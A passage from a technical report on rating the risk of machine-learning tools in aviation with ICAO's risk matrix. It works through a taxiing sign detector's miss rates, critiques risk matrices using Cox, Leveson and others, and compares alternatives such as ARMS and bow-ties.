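One 95 per cent figure describes how often a test would mislead and the other describes a belief, so they are not quite equivalent, but comparing them still shows how much time a defensible prior can save. An engineer who is only half sure saves none. The saving is a fraction of the required hours, so it helps little with the smallest targets. For a target of one in a billion, an engineer with the same 90 per cent confidence in a rate ten times better would still need 830 million hours of service. The method therefore answers the objection that Bayesian priors are arbitrary, but it doesn't overturn the 1993 conclusion.

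For machine learning, the 90 per cent is hard to justify. The development process offers little support, because the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard for it is still a draft and there is no record yet of how products built to that standard perform.

Other researchers estimate the reliability of learned models from data. Pai describes how Dong and colleagues (2023) adapted the operational profile from conventional software to neural networks that classify images. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Scheerer and colleagues (2024) put a lower bound on a network's reliability using conformal prediction, which derives guaranteed error limits from examples kept out of training. These guarantees hold as long as future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, so they can also fail in a stormy summer.

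### Simulation, shadow operation, reports and judgement

**Simulation** is most useful for rare cases. One in 10,000 of the tool's suggestions is made during an emergency descent, but a simulator can produce 3,000 such cases in a day. If the tool handles all of them correctly, its error rate in emergency descents is probably below 1 in 1,000. Such errors would then make up at most about one in 10 million of all suggestions, a figure that would take 30 million trials to support in ordinary traffic. The estimate depends on the simulator being realistic. If its pilots always descend smoothly and real ones don't, the team has measured the tool's performance under conditions it won't meet in service.

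**In shadow operation**, the tool receives live traffic while controllers work as before and don't see its output. This tests the tool on the real mix of inputs at no risk. Three months would yield 30,000 suggestions, enough to bound the rate of any error that never appeared at about 1 in 10,000, if the suggestions were independent. But a trial from January to March would include few thunderstorms. The results are also hard to mark. If the tool predicts a conflict and the controller turns one of the aircraft for some other reason, nobody can know whether the prediction was right. And since controllers don't see the suggestions, shadow operation cannot show how often they would accept a bad one. The likelihood of a loss of separation depends on that as well as on how often the tool makes bad suggestions.

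**Incident reports** come from real use, but they include only what someone noticed and thought worth reporting. A controller who quickly rejects an obviously bad suggestion is unlikely to report it. The number of reports also means little until the team divides it by the number of suggestions. Reports from other users of the same version are more useful than they would be for most equipment, because every copy of a static model makes the same errors. However, the traffic that triggers those errors may be much more common for some users than for others.

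Assessors use **expert judgement** when they lack data, and in practice it probably determines most likelihood numbers. The UK MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for British defence projects, lists it alongside historical data as a source of estimates. ICAO advises using a team rather than one person and involving staff from the operation concerned, but warns that different people can still reach very different ratings.

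Structured methods reduce the problem. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, each expert privately gives a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The experts also answer test questions from the same field to which the organiser already knows the answers. For the conflict tool, these might be how often controllers overrode earlier tools, or how many emergency descents the sector had last year. If an expert's ranges contain the true answer for only four questions out of ten, the organiser gives that person's estimates less weight. Even a well-calibrated group may all misjudge something none of them has seen.

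Leveson would rate the strength of the controls instead of estimating frequency. In one version, causes that engineers can eliminate through design get the best rating, followed by causes that the design can make less frequent, and then causes that people or equipment can detect and correct. Causes that only training and procedures can address get the worst rating. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, presents a matrix based on the same principle.

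This suits a new component, because a team can examine its controls before it has an operating record. It would also show how much the conflict tool depends on the controller's vigilance. But a strong control against a common cause may still leave more accidents than a weak control against a very rare one. Leveson acknowledges the assumption that stronger controls make harm less likely, and defends it as better than relying on old failure rates or inventing new ones. That defence is reasonable for a tool with no history, but it becomes weaker as operating data accumulate.

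### Writing the uncertainty down

The risk index does not show how good the evidence behind it is, so the register needs to record that separately. A team can add one column for the range of matrix cells consistent with the evidence and another for the evidence itself. The entries for the conflict tool, again with invented results, might read as follows.

| Consequence | Index | Range | Evidence |
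|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | 5D | 5D | Three months in shadow: 31 wrong in 30,000 |
| Loss of separation | 3C | 3C to 4C | The shadow result, with controllers judged to accept between 1 and 10 per cent of errors |
| Collision | 1A | 1A to 2A | The row above, with a judged chance that a loss of separation ends in a collision |

The evidence gets thinner towards the bottom of the table, where the harm is greatest. The bare indices would give no hint of that.

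When a team must use a single number, the most likely value is a poor choice. Suppose the team is 90 per cent sure that a failure rate is 1 in 10,000 but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. The average weighted by belief is about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance of the higher rate. The team could rate that average, or the upper bound from a test. It could also add a safety margin for unrecognised risks, as Benjamin and colleagues propose. The size of their margin depends on how new and complex the system is and how much schedule pressure its builders were under. A margin that multiplies the rate by five would turn one loss of separation in eight years into one in about 20 months.

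Researchers on automated driving have gone further and given uncertainty its own number. Pai mentions work by Burton and colleagues (2024) that uses subjective logic, in which an assessor divides their opinion between belief, disbelief and "don't know". A new component could then start with most of the weight on "don't know", which has no equivalent in ICAO's five levels.

Ranges also help a team decide where to focus its effort. Both 3C and 4C are yellow, so narrowing that range would not change the tolerability of the loss of separation. A range from 2D to 3D runs from green to yellow, so another month of shadow operation could determine whether the organisation has to do more.

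## A worked example: rating a detector of no-entry signs

Pai's study of a no-entry sign detector includes enough numbers to trace one risk from a certification objective to a cell in ICAO's matrix. Pai covers the manufacturer's part, which is to turn an objective for the aircraft into a requirement for a neural network. This report adds a calculation about hard signs and then the airline's part.

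### The system

The detector is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, which Pai adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pre-processing turns video from the aircraft's forward-facing camera into images like those the network was trained on. The network classifies each image as containing a no-entry sign or not. Post-processing confirms a sign if enough of 12 successive results are positive, in any order. A conventional controller then sends an alert to the cockpit or a signal to the brakes. Pai considers only the alert.

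No-entry signs mark places such as a one-way taxiway or a road that crosses the aircraft's path. The crew should see the sign and slow down without help, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Pai therefore keeps the 2024 study's classification of a lost or faulty alert as minor, meaning it slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly adds to the crew's work.

At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the 3 seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking hard. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

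### From 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000

The objective for a minor failure condition is an average probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai takes it from the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which is non-mandatory guidance for small aeroplanes. The FAA calculates the average by dividing the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours they will fly. An aeroplane based at an airport where the signs are hard to detect can therefore have a much higher failure rate than the average while the type as a whole meets the objective.

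Engineers divide such an objective among the parts of a system with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to its possible causes. The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, either a false alert or a missing one. The branches below it cover the flight warning system, the controller, random hardware failures and the machine-learning component. Pai follows the usual practice of assigning no probability to errors in the conventional software, but does assign one to the machine-learning component, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

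The tree allows the component to miss a sign on 4 in 10,000 flights. This is a tenth of the whole objective, which comes to 4 in 1,000 over a four-hour flight. Pai then halves the component's limit to 2 in 10,000 because an aircraft passes two no-entry signs on an average flight. He labels the result "per flight", but halving makes sense only if the new limit applies to each sign, and his later formula also describes a single sign. The calculations below treat it as a limit per sign.

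### From a missed sign to a missed image

The developers can measure how often the network misses a sign in an image, so Pai needs to connect that rate to the rate of missed signs. He requires at least 6 detections out of 12 to confirm a sign. The component therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a missed sign is

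P = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. With p = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7 in 100,000, and the probability of exactly eight is 0.3 in 100,000. The remaining terms are negligible, so the total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the objective allows.

The result is very sensitive to p, because its main term contains p to the seventh power. Raising p from 0.1 to about 0.124 brings the total to 2 in 10,000, which uses up the whole margin. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and treats 0.124 as the limit for the network's true error rate.

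Other combinations would also work. By Pai's reading of his graph, the allowable image miss rate is about 0.177 if the rule requires 5 detections, but only about 0.087 if it requires 7. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different formula in 2024 and chosen 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. With those values, Pai's formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the halved objective.

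A test can only estimate the true miss rate, so Pai also works out how many samples the estimate needs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over η independent samples is further than ε from the true value:

chance ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and the chance at 1 in 1,000. The inequality then requires ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 independent samples. He calls this figure pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which he mentions as an alternative, would require only about 6,800 samples.

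### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

The formula for missed signs treats the images as independent, although Pai admits that successive frames of one scene are not.

He defends the assumption mainly by saying that it is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must then check with correlated images. He adds that random misses lie between the best case, where the network gets every image right, and the worst, where it gets every image wrong.

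The main defence holds if the engineers test the requirement for whole signs, but not if they test only the image miss rate. At an average image miss rate of 0.1, the network misses an average of 1.2 images per sign. If it missed one or two images of every sign, the component would never miss a sign. If it missed exactly seven images of some signs and none of the others, the component would miss 17 per cent of signs, even though both networks meet the requirement for images. The point about best and worst cases doesn't help either, because a real network can easily fall between the random case and the worst case.

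Like Pai, *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), which deals with cars, assumes independence over time, and it notes that other work does too. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls this assumption unrealistic for detectors that update often, because detections close together in time are highly correlated. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for automated driving, takes a more careful approach. It relates errors in single frames to errors in sequences with a formula that can differ between driving conditions.

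Research on cars also suggests what makes a sign hard to recognize. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) showed five vision models a stop sign as seen from a simulated car approaching at 30 miles per hour. They tried 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction, then another 1,056 that included harsher conditions. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, impaired the models most, and obstructions delayed recognition. A bank of fog or a parked truck will usually affect all 12 images.

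The models also did worse at greater distances, but this variation within one approach is harmless, unlike variation between signs. A network that missed 20 per cent of the first six images and none of the last six would still have an average miss rate of 0.1, but it could never miss seven images.

### One hard sign in a hundred

This calculation uses invented inputs and does not come from Pai. Suppose 1 per cent of the signs that aircraft pass are hard to detect, and the network misses them in 90 per cent of images. Its miss rate on the other signs is 9.2 per cent, which keeps the average miss rate at 10 per cent. The calculation still assumes that images within each group are independent, which favours the detector.

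| Signs | Share of signs | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 per cent | 9.2 per cent | 3 in 100,000 |
| Hard | 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| All | 100 per cent | 10 per cent | about 1 in 100 |

The component now misses 200 times as many signs as Pai's formula predicts and 50 times as many as the objective allows. Nearly all the missed signs are hard ones. At this image miss rate, the component would fail the objective even if only about one sign in 6,700 were hard.

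The developer will not find the problem by only averaging over images, but can find it in the same images by counting misses by sign. Suppose the test set has 26,400 images from 2,200 approaches to different signs. If the misses were independent, the developer should expect about 0.1 missed signs, in practice none. If 1 per cent of the signs are hard, the expected number is 22.

The approaches must be to different signs for this to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to runway detection by splitting its data by runway rather than by image. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) specified images from three American airports in four kinds of weather, and more pictures from those airports would not add many new signs. To show directly that the component meets 2 in 10,000, the developer would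 need about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed sign, by the usual rule for a test without failures.

The manufacturer could instead exclude signs that are hard to detect from the operational design domain. The runway study does something similar by considering only clear daylight and a fully visible runway. But an airline whose aircraft taxi past the excluded signs still has to rate the risk.

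### From missed signs to a matrix cell

Suppose a large airline makes 10,000 flights a week and each flight passes two no-entry signs. The seven-level likelihood scale in ICAO's 2023 guide fits an operation of about this size.

| Level | Typical rate | Typical frequency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 1 in 140 flights | Ten a day | More than 3.5 a day |
| P4 | 1 in 1,100 | Once a day | 2.9 a week to 3.5 a day |
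| P3 | 1 in 10,000 | Once a week | 1.3 a month to 2.9 a week |
| P2 | 1 in 100,000 | Every two months | 2.2 a year to 1.3 a month |
| P1 | 1 in 500,000 | Once a year | Once in 3.2 years to 2.2 a year |
| P0 | 1 in 5 million | Once in 10 years | Once in 32 years to once in 3.2 years |
| Pe | 1 in 50 million | Once in 100 years | Once in 320 years to once in 32 years |

The guide pairs this scale with a larger matrix that has more than three colours. To use ICAO's standard matrix, the airline has to convert seven levels into five. The simplest way is to keep the numbers for P1 to P5 and count P0 and Pe as 1. The airline then gets these results for a missed alert.

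| Case | Missed alerts a week | Likelihood | If severity is D | If severity is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent images, miss rate 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 3D, yellow | 3C, yellow |
| Component that just meets 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 4D, yellow | 4C, yellow |
| 1 per cent of signs are hard | 200 | 5 | 5D, yellow | 5C, red |

At severity D, missing 200 times as many alerts does not change the colour, because the yellow zone covers a very wide range of risks. At severity C, the higher miss rate on hard signs moves the risk from tolerable to intolerable, and the airline must mitigate it immediately or stop using the alert. An airline that accepted the manufacturer's figure without asking how the images were related would have recorded 3C and kept using the alert.

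Even two yellow cells can lead to different decisions. In examples from ICAO's guide, a company might accept a risk rated 3D once its safety review board has formally agreed, but accept one rated 3C only with mitigations in place and for only a month or 50 flight hours.

The likelihood numbers depend heavily on the scale. ICAO's standard table gives a 5 to an event that "has occurred frequently". An event that happens every week fits that description, so the independent case would also be a 5 and the hard signs would not change the cell.

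In the independent case, a small airline with 100 flights a week would miss an alert about once in two years. That is P1 in the frequency column, which gives 1D, a green cell. But the rate is still 1 in 10,000 flights, which gives 3D, a yellow cell, if the airline uses the rate column. The two columns agree only for an airline of roughly the size the scale was written for, so the small airline must choose one of them or write its own scale.

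### Does "minor" mean D?

The manufacturer's "minor" overlaps with ICAO's D, and an airline might take the D straight from it. A 2022 FAA proposal in the Federal Register describes a minor failure condition as one that doesn't significantly reduce safety and that the crew can easily handle, with extra work such as a routine change of flight plan. ICAO's D covers nuisances, but it also includes minor incidents and the use of emergency procedures, which sound rather worse than a routine change of plan.

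The classification also depends on what the crew does with the system. Dmitriev and colleagues described three versions of their sign detector in 2023. The first only shows pilots the signs it finds, and its failures are minor because the pilots keep watching for signs themselves. The second can trigger a cockpit warning or the brakes, and they gave it assurance level C, the usual level for major failures. The third supports fully autonomous taxiing and needs level B or A. Pai's alert resembles the warning in the second version, but its failure counts as minor. The difference may be due to the braking, which Pai leaves out.

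An airline can reasonably start with a severity rating of D if its crews look for every sign themselves. After a year of reliable alerts, they may look less carefully. A missing alert would then significantly reduce the safety margin, which is part of ICAO's description of severity C.

### A missed alert is not yet an incursion

The airline should not rate the severity as C just because a missed alert could end with an aircraft on a road. The crew would also have to overlook the sign, so that outcome is much rarer than a missed alert. Combining the severity of an aircraft on a road with the frequency of missed alerts would repeat the mistake in ICAO's parked-aircraft example.

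The incursion therefore needs its own line in the register. Suppose crews overlook one sign in 100,000, or about ten a year across the large airline. Suppose also that an overlooked sign always leads to an incursion unless the alert sounds, and that the alert always prevents it. Finally, suppose the airline rates an incursion as a serious incident, C.

| Case | Incursions with no alert | Cell |
|---|---|---|
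| Independent images | One in 1,900 years | 1C, green |
| 1 per cent hard signs, crews overlook all signs equally often | One in 10 years | 1C, green |
| 1 per cent hard signs, which account for half of the signs that crews overlook | Five a year | 2C, yellow |

The last case is probably closer to reality than the one above it, because fog and parked trucks hide signs from people as well as from cameras. In that case, the alert prevents only half of the ten incursions a year that would happen without it. To find out which case applies, the airline would have to compare where crews have overlooked signs with where the detector misses them.

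Some signs, such as one in an unusual style, may be hard for the network to detect but easy for a pilot to read. The airline would see many missed alerts at such a sign but few incursions.

### False alerts

Pai's requirements leave out false alerts, which he says makes them too optimistic. He also assumes that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign. In a demonstration of cockpit alerts for aircraft on the ground, SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management, identified nuisance and false alerts as the main factor affecting safety.

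A rough calculation, again with invented inputs, shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose the network wrongly sees a sign in 10 per cent of images that contain none, and the errors are independent. It will report at least 6 signs in 12 images about once in 1,850 sequences. A ten-minute taxi contains about 490 sequences of 1.2 seconds, so the crew would get a false alert on about one taxi in four. If the rate were 1 per cent instead, false alerts of this kind would almost disappear. An advertising board that looks like a sign could still set off the alert every time an aircraft passed it.

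The manufacturer could require 7 detections instead of 6, which would make false alerts about 11 times rarer at the 10 per cent rate. But the network would then miss a sign if it failed on only 6 images, and missed signs would become about 11 times more common. Even with independent images, the network would miss 5 signs in 10,000, more than twice the objective.

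## What a matrix cell can and cannot say

The sign detector can miss 200 times as many alerts and still move only from 3D to 5D, which are both yellow, so the matrix measures risk very coarsely. How much this matters depends on what kind of scale the ratings form, whether a worse colour reliably indicates a larger risk, and whether two people rating the same consequence choose the same cell.

### Ranks are not quantities

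ICAO's likelihood numbers form an ordinal scale, so they give only an order. An event rated 4 is more likely than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as likely. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) describes 24 problems with risk matrices, several of which come from treating ranks as amounts.

How much more likely level 4 is than level 2 depends on the scale, so a likelihood of 4 cannot be read as twice a likelihood of 2. On the seven-level scale applied to the sign detector, level 4 is about 90 times as frequent as level 2. On another sample scale in ICAO's guide, level 4 starts at a probability of 65 per cent and level 2 ends at 35 per cent, so the ratio can be as low as about two.

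Many organisations turn severity into a number and multiply it by likelihood. This is a mistake because the ranking of risks can then depend on how the levels are numbered. If A to E become 5 to 1, 3D scores 3 × 2 = 6 and 1A scores 1 × 5 = 5, so 3D ranks higher. If the team instead numbers the levels on both scales 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, from lowest to highest, 3D scores 4 × 2 = 8 and 1A scores 1 × 16 = 16, so 1A ranks higher, even though the team's assessment of both risks is the same. ICAO's severity letters make this mistake harder, but a team can still convert them to numbers when it puts the risk register into a spreadsheet.

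### A larger risk with a milder colour

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) compared matrix ratings with risk calculated as frequency multiplied by severity, where severity is an amount, such as money lost, rather than a rank. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the larger risk the lower rating.

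Krisper repeats an example that Cox and colleagues worked out for an American military matrix. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak's severity counts as negligible, which makes it a medium risk, while the second's counts as marginal or critical, which makes it a high risk. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

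The same can happen on ICAO's matrix. Suppose an air traffic service gives a likelihood of 3 to events that happen one to ten times a year, and 2 to events that happen less than once a year but more than once in ten years. It rates the severity of 10 to 100 hours of delay as minor (D).

| Error | Times a year | Delay each time | Delay per year | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needless reroute | 1.1 | 11 hours | 12 hours | 3D, yellow |
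| An area wrongly shown as closed | 0.9 | 90 hours | 81 hours | 2D, green |

The green risk causes nearly seven times as much delay as the yellow one.

Such reversals become systematic when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that severe outcomes are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, a matrix with two levels on each scale, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and let the constant be 0.75.

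| Severity | Frequency | Calculated risk | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, low | 0.65, high | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375, low | 0.375, low | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.65, high | 0.1, low | 0.065 | Medium |

With these numbers, every risk that the matrix rates low is larger than every risk that it rates medium. Using the matrix to decide which of two differently rated risks is larger would therefore always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

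Safety management tends to produce a negative correlation between likelihood and severity, because organisations work hardest on outcomes that are both common and severe. Trained models are likely to show it too. The conflict tool, for example, makes few of its errors in emergency descents, where they could be fatal. On ICAO's matrix, the correlation often leads to different risks getting the same colour, rather than the smaller risk being ranked above the larger one. The three lines in the tool's register were 5D, 3C and 1A, all yellow, so the colour does not help the service decide which to work on first.

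Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that could contaminate donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was −0.81, but the real data produced no reversal. The researchers found one only after adding points generated from a curve fitted to the data. The green category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

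This was a fairly easy test, because all infections in the same severity category had the same severity value, which removes one source of reversals. The calculated risk is also a questionable standard. By the researchers' figures, a virus in the lowest severity category is 30 times as great a risk as HIV, simply because it is so common. That is true only if 10,000 of those infections do as much harm as one case of HIV.

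### Cox's conditions and ICAO's colours

Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix to prevent the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A gradual rise in likelihood and severity must not lead straight from green to red. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

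The first condition alone prevents a red cell from sharing a border with a green one. Equal risks lie on a falling curve, because a more severe outcome has to be rarer to give the same product of likelihood and severity. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across them. If a red cell and a green cell shared a border, part of the green cell would lie above a curve crossing it and would carry more risk than the part of the red cell below the curve.

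| What follows from Cox's conditions | ICAO's example matrix |
|---|---|
| No red cell shares an edge with a green cell | Met |
| No step up in both ratings leads from green straight to red | Met |
| All cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity are green | Broken by 1A, 4E and 5E |
| No cell in the second-lowest row or column is red | Met |

If both scales run evenly from 0 to 1, the largest risk in any of the three offending cells is 0.2, while the smallest in any red cell is 0.32. Cox would make all three green. But on that scale the worst catastrophe is only a quarter worse than the worst hazardous outcome, which describes air accidents poorly, so ICAO has good reason to keep 1A yellow.

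ICAO's colours make more sense if each level is several times the one below. If severities E to A are numbered 1 to 5 and added to the likelihood number, every cell with a total of 8 or more is red, every cell with 4 or less is green, and the rest are yellow, except for 1B, which totals 5 but is green. Adding ranks is valid only if every step on either scale multiplies the underlying amount by the same factor. ICAO gives no such factor for severity, so although the pattern shows that the colouring is orderly, it doesn't establish that the colouring is right.

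Many other matrices are worse. A review of published examples in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that most had illogical colours, including some red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

Cell 1B deserves some care with a new model. A team that lowers the rating of a hazardous outcome from 2B to 1B no longer has to mitigate the risk, but for a component with no history, the difference between "very unlikely" and "almost inconceivable" may be one person's opinion.

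### Do people choose the same cell?

Cox's analysis takes the ratings as given, but people also disagree about them. For *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, researchers at a large European airline asked ten accident investigators to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events. The investigators' agreement was low to moderate. The researchers also used software to weigh the judgement of 14 experienced pilots, and found only four reliable enough to use as experts.

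These investigators rated events that had already happened. A team rating a new conflict tool must also predict how controllers will treat its suggestions, so its members are unlikely to agree more closely than the investigators did.

Practice may not make assessors agree. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this variation to differences in worldview and belief that people seldom state. Colleagues at one airline probably share more assumptions than those assessors did, but they may disagree just as deeply about how far to trust a trained model.

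Even when people agree on a cell, they may misunderstand it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested members of the British public on imaginary flood risks. In the first experiment, with 1,426 people, those who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers to 18 comparison questions, not significantly different from the 7.2 averaged by those who read a short text. The second experiment, with 1,273 people, used scales on which each level was five times the one below. People who saw the levels labelled 1 to 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, compared with 10.4 for those who saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

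Safety staff should do better than the public, but ICAO's likelihood labels also run from 1 to 5. An organisation that has assigned frequencies to them could print those frequencies on the matrix, so that nobody mistakes a step from 3 to 4 for a small one.

Colour can also distort decisions. In studies by the Winton Centre, a risk communication group at the University of Cambridge, people preferred changes that moved a risk into a cell of another colour. The most numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. Suppose each likelihood level is ten times the one below, and a service can make only one change, lowering either 4C to 3C or 2C to 1C. Lowering 4C to 3C prevents 100 times as many serious incidents, but the risk stays in a yellow cell, while lowering 2C to 1C moves it from yellow to green.

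### What ICAO concedes, and what a trained model adds

ICAO's *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023), which contains the parked-aircraft example, makes many of the same criticisms. Some of the weaknesses are worse when the matrix is used to rate a trained model.

Cells 5E (frequent, negligible) and 3B (remote, hazardous) share a colour, although ICAO would expect an organisation to act on 3B and not necessarily on 5E. A single flaw in a model can cause both risks. If the conflict tool misjudges how fast some aircraft climb, it may give a harmless false warning every day and, once in several years, suggest a climb into the path of another aircraft. The daily warning will attract the complaints, and the shared colour doesn't show that the rare suggestion matters more.

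ICAO also accepts that different users can reach opposite ratings of the same risk. Engineers who disagree about a brake can check its maintenance record, but a new model has no such record. One person may use the developer's error rate as the likelihood, while another counts only the errors that controllers miss. For the conflict tool, their figures would differ by a factor of 100. The problem is smaller for severity, because a collision does the same harm whatever caused it.

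The matrix also handles combined risks poorly, and a model makes this considerably worse. Suppose a tool causes a minor nuisance three times a year, which is 3D on the scale used above for delays. If the team splits this risk evenly among six kinds of traffic, the event on each line of the register occurs once in two years and is rated 2D, so one yellow risk becomes six green ones. Separate parts in equipment give a team a natural way to divide the risks, but the team can divide a model's inputs as finely as it likes. Separate lines are still useful for dangerous cases such as emergency descents, provided the register also keeps a line for the total.

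ICAO says some users "cook" definitions or data to reach a green cell. Inspectors also find users who rate only a harmless consequence and leave out the realistic ones. Both practices are easier with a trained model. Pai calculates that the same sign detector misses one image in ten, one sign in 20,000 and one alert in 10,000 flights. All three figures are correct, so a team can quote whichever suits it. With an advisory tool, a team can rate only the harmless case in which the controller ignores the advice.

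ICAO also warns that a matrix is impractical when several organisations are responsible for the mitigations and define likelihood differently, as can happen with runway incursions. Buying a machine-learning model adds a supplier, but so does buying most other equipment, so machine learning does not make this problem much worse.

### Leveson's changes to the matrix

Leveson objects to the matrix's scales and also to what people rate with it. They often rate failures of single parts, so they overlook accidents in which several small failures coincide or every part works as specified.

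Her main example is an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was redundant and the software development was rigorous. But redundancy does not correct design errors, and rigorous programming does not correct a mistaken requirement. An STPA study found realistic ways that this loss and the other failures dismissed as improbable could occur. A team could make the same error with a trained model by treating the model's development assurance level as evidence of a low likelihood.

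Leveson would start with the losses that matter most to the people concerned, and rate the dangerous system states that lead to them. ICAO would usually call those states consequences, so a team that follows ICAO's method properly already does something close to this. Her other general proposal, to rate the strength of the controls instead of frequency, departs further from ICAO's method.

She also describes a scheme designed for a NASA project on new air traffic control tools. The existing system was already very safe, so the analysts asked how much each tool might degrade it. They considered whether the tool would reduce safety margins, make controllers less aware of the situation, change the skills they need to back it up, introduce failures that are hard to control, or weaken existing protections.

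These questions suit the conflict tool well. The first would have drawn attention to the shrinking distance between crossing aircraft, even though no single crossing would have been rated yellow. But the project then converted the answers, which were mostly high, medium or low, into numbers and combined them into a weighted total. That is close to the arithmetic on ranks that Leveson says the ordinary matrix cannot support, so the separate answers are probably more useful than the total.

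Leveson knows of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, and she offers no such evaluation of her own proposals. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

### The case for keeping it

ICAO recommends the matrix largely because it is simple. A small operator needs only a paper template and clear instructions, and senior managers can quickly see where the worst risks are. The matrix also gives pilots, engineers and accountants a common vocabulary. The Sutherland experiments weaken the claim that the format makes risks easier to understand, but the discussion needed to fill in the matrix may still be useful.

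The best argument for rating a risk is that the rating leaves a record people can check against later events. A full calculation would leave a better record, but a small organisation might never finish one.

Defenders' other argument, that the matrix is for ranking risks rather than measuring them, is less convincing because the matrix ranks risks wrongly in Cox's examples. A well-coloured matrix can separate very large risks from very small ones, which is enough to decide whether a risk needs a manager's attention. But 12 of ICAO's 25 cells are yellow, and the matrix offers little help in choosing among the risks in those cells.

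### Four ways to rate one bad suggestion

Suppose the conflict tool suggests a climb that looks right but would bring two aircraft too close.

**Event risk classification** applies after something has happened. It is part of Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), a method that aviation safety professionals developed mainly for airlines. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes the method. Suppose the controller issues the climb, the ground system's conflict alert sounds, and the controller turns one aircraft away in time. The analyst first asks what accident would have been most credible if the event had escalated, which in this case is a mid-air collision. The analyst then asks how effective the remaining barriers were, which in this case were only the cockpit collision-avoidance equipment and the pilots' lookout.

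The two answers select a cell in a four-by-four matrix with values from 1 to 2,500. If the controller had rejected the suggestion at once, the conflict alert would also have still been available as a backup, and the value would be lower. The service can add up the values of many events to see whether the risk is growing, but the total is only as reliable as the weights assigned to the cells.

The ARMS method does not require anyone to estimate how often the event will recur, so a lack of event history is not a problem. ICAO considers its ratings far less subjective than those of an ordinary matrix. But the method cannot help a service decide whether to introduce the tool. It also scores only the one event, although a static model will make the same error whenever the same traffic returns. The group behind ARMS no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the method since 2010.

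**A bow-tie** covers the same barriers before anything has happened. The team can record weaknesses, such as the model and the conventional rechecking program using the same radar data, along with who looks after each barrier and how the service will know that it still works. This produces a list of work but does not estimate likelihood or decide whether the risk is tolerable.

A quantitative fault tree can show how much the shared radar data matter. This example uses the earlier figures, which gave a loss of separation about once in eight years, and assumes that the rechecking program misses 5 per cent of wrong suggestions when its data are good.

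| Assumption | Losses of separation |
|---|---|
| No rechecking program | One in 8 years |
| The program's misses are independent of the model's errors | One in 170 years |
| One wrong suggestion in five comes from bad radar data, which also defeats the program | One in 35 years |

A team that assumed independence would overstate the program's benefit almost fivefold. For air traffic automation, SafeTeam suggests Bayesian belief networks, which can represent shared causes directly.

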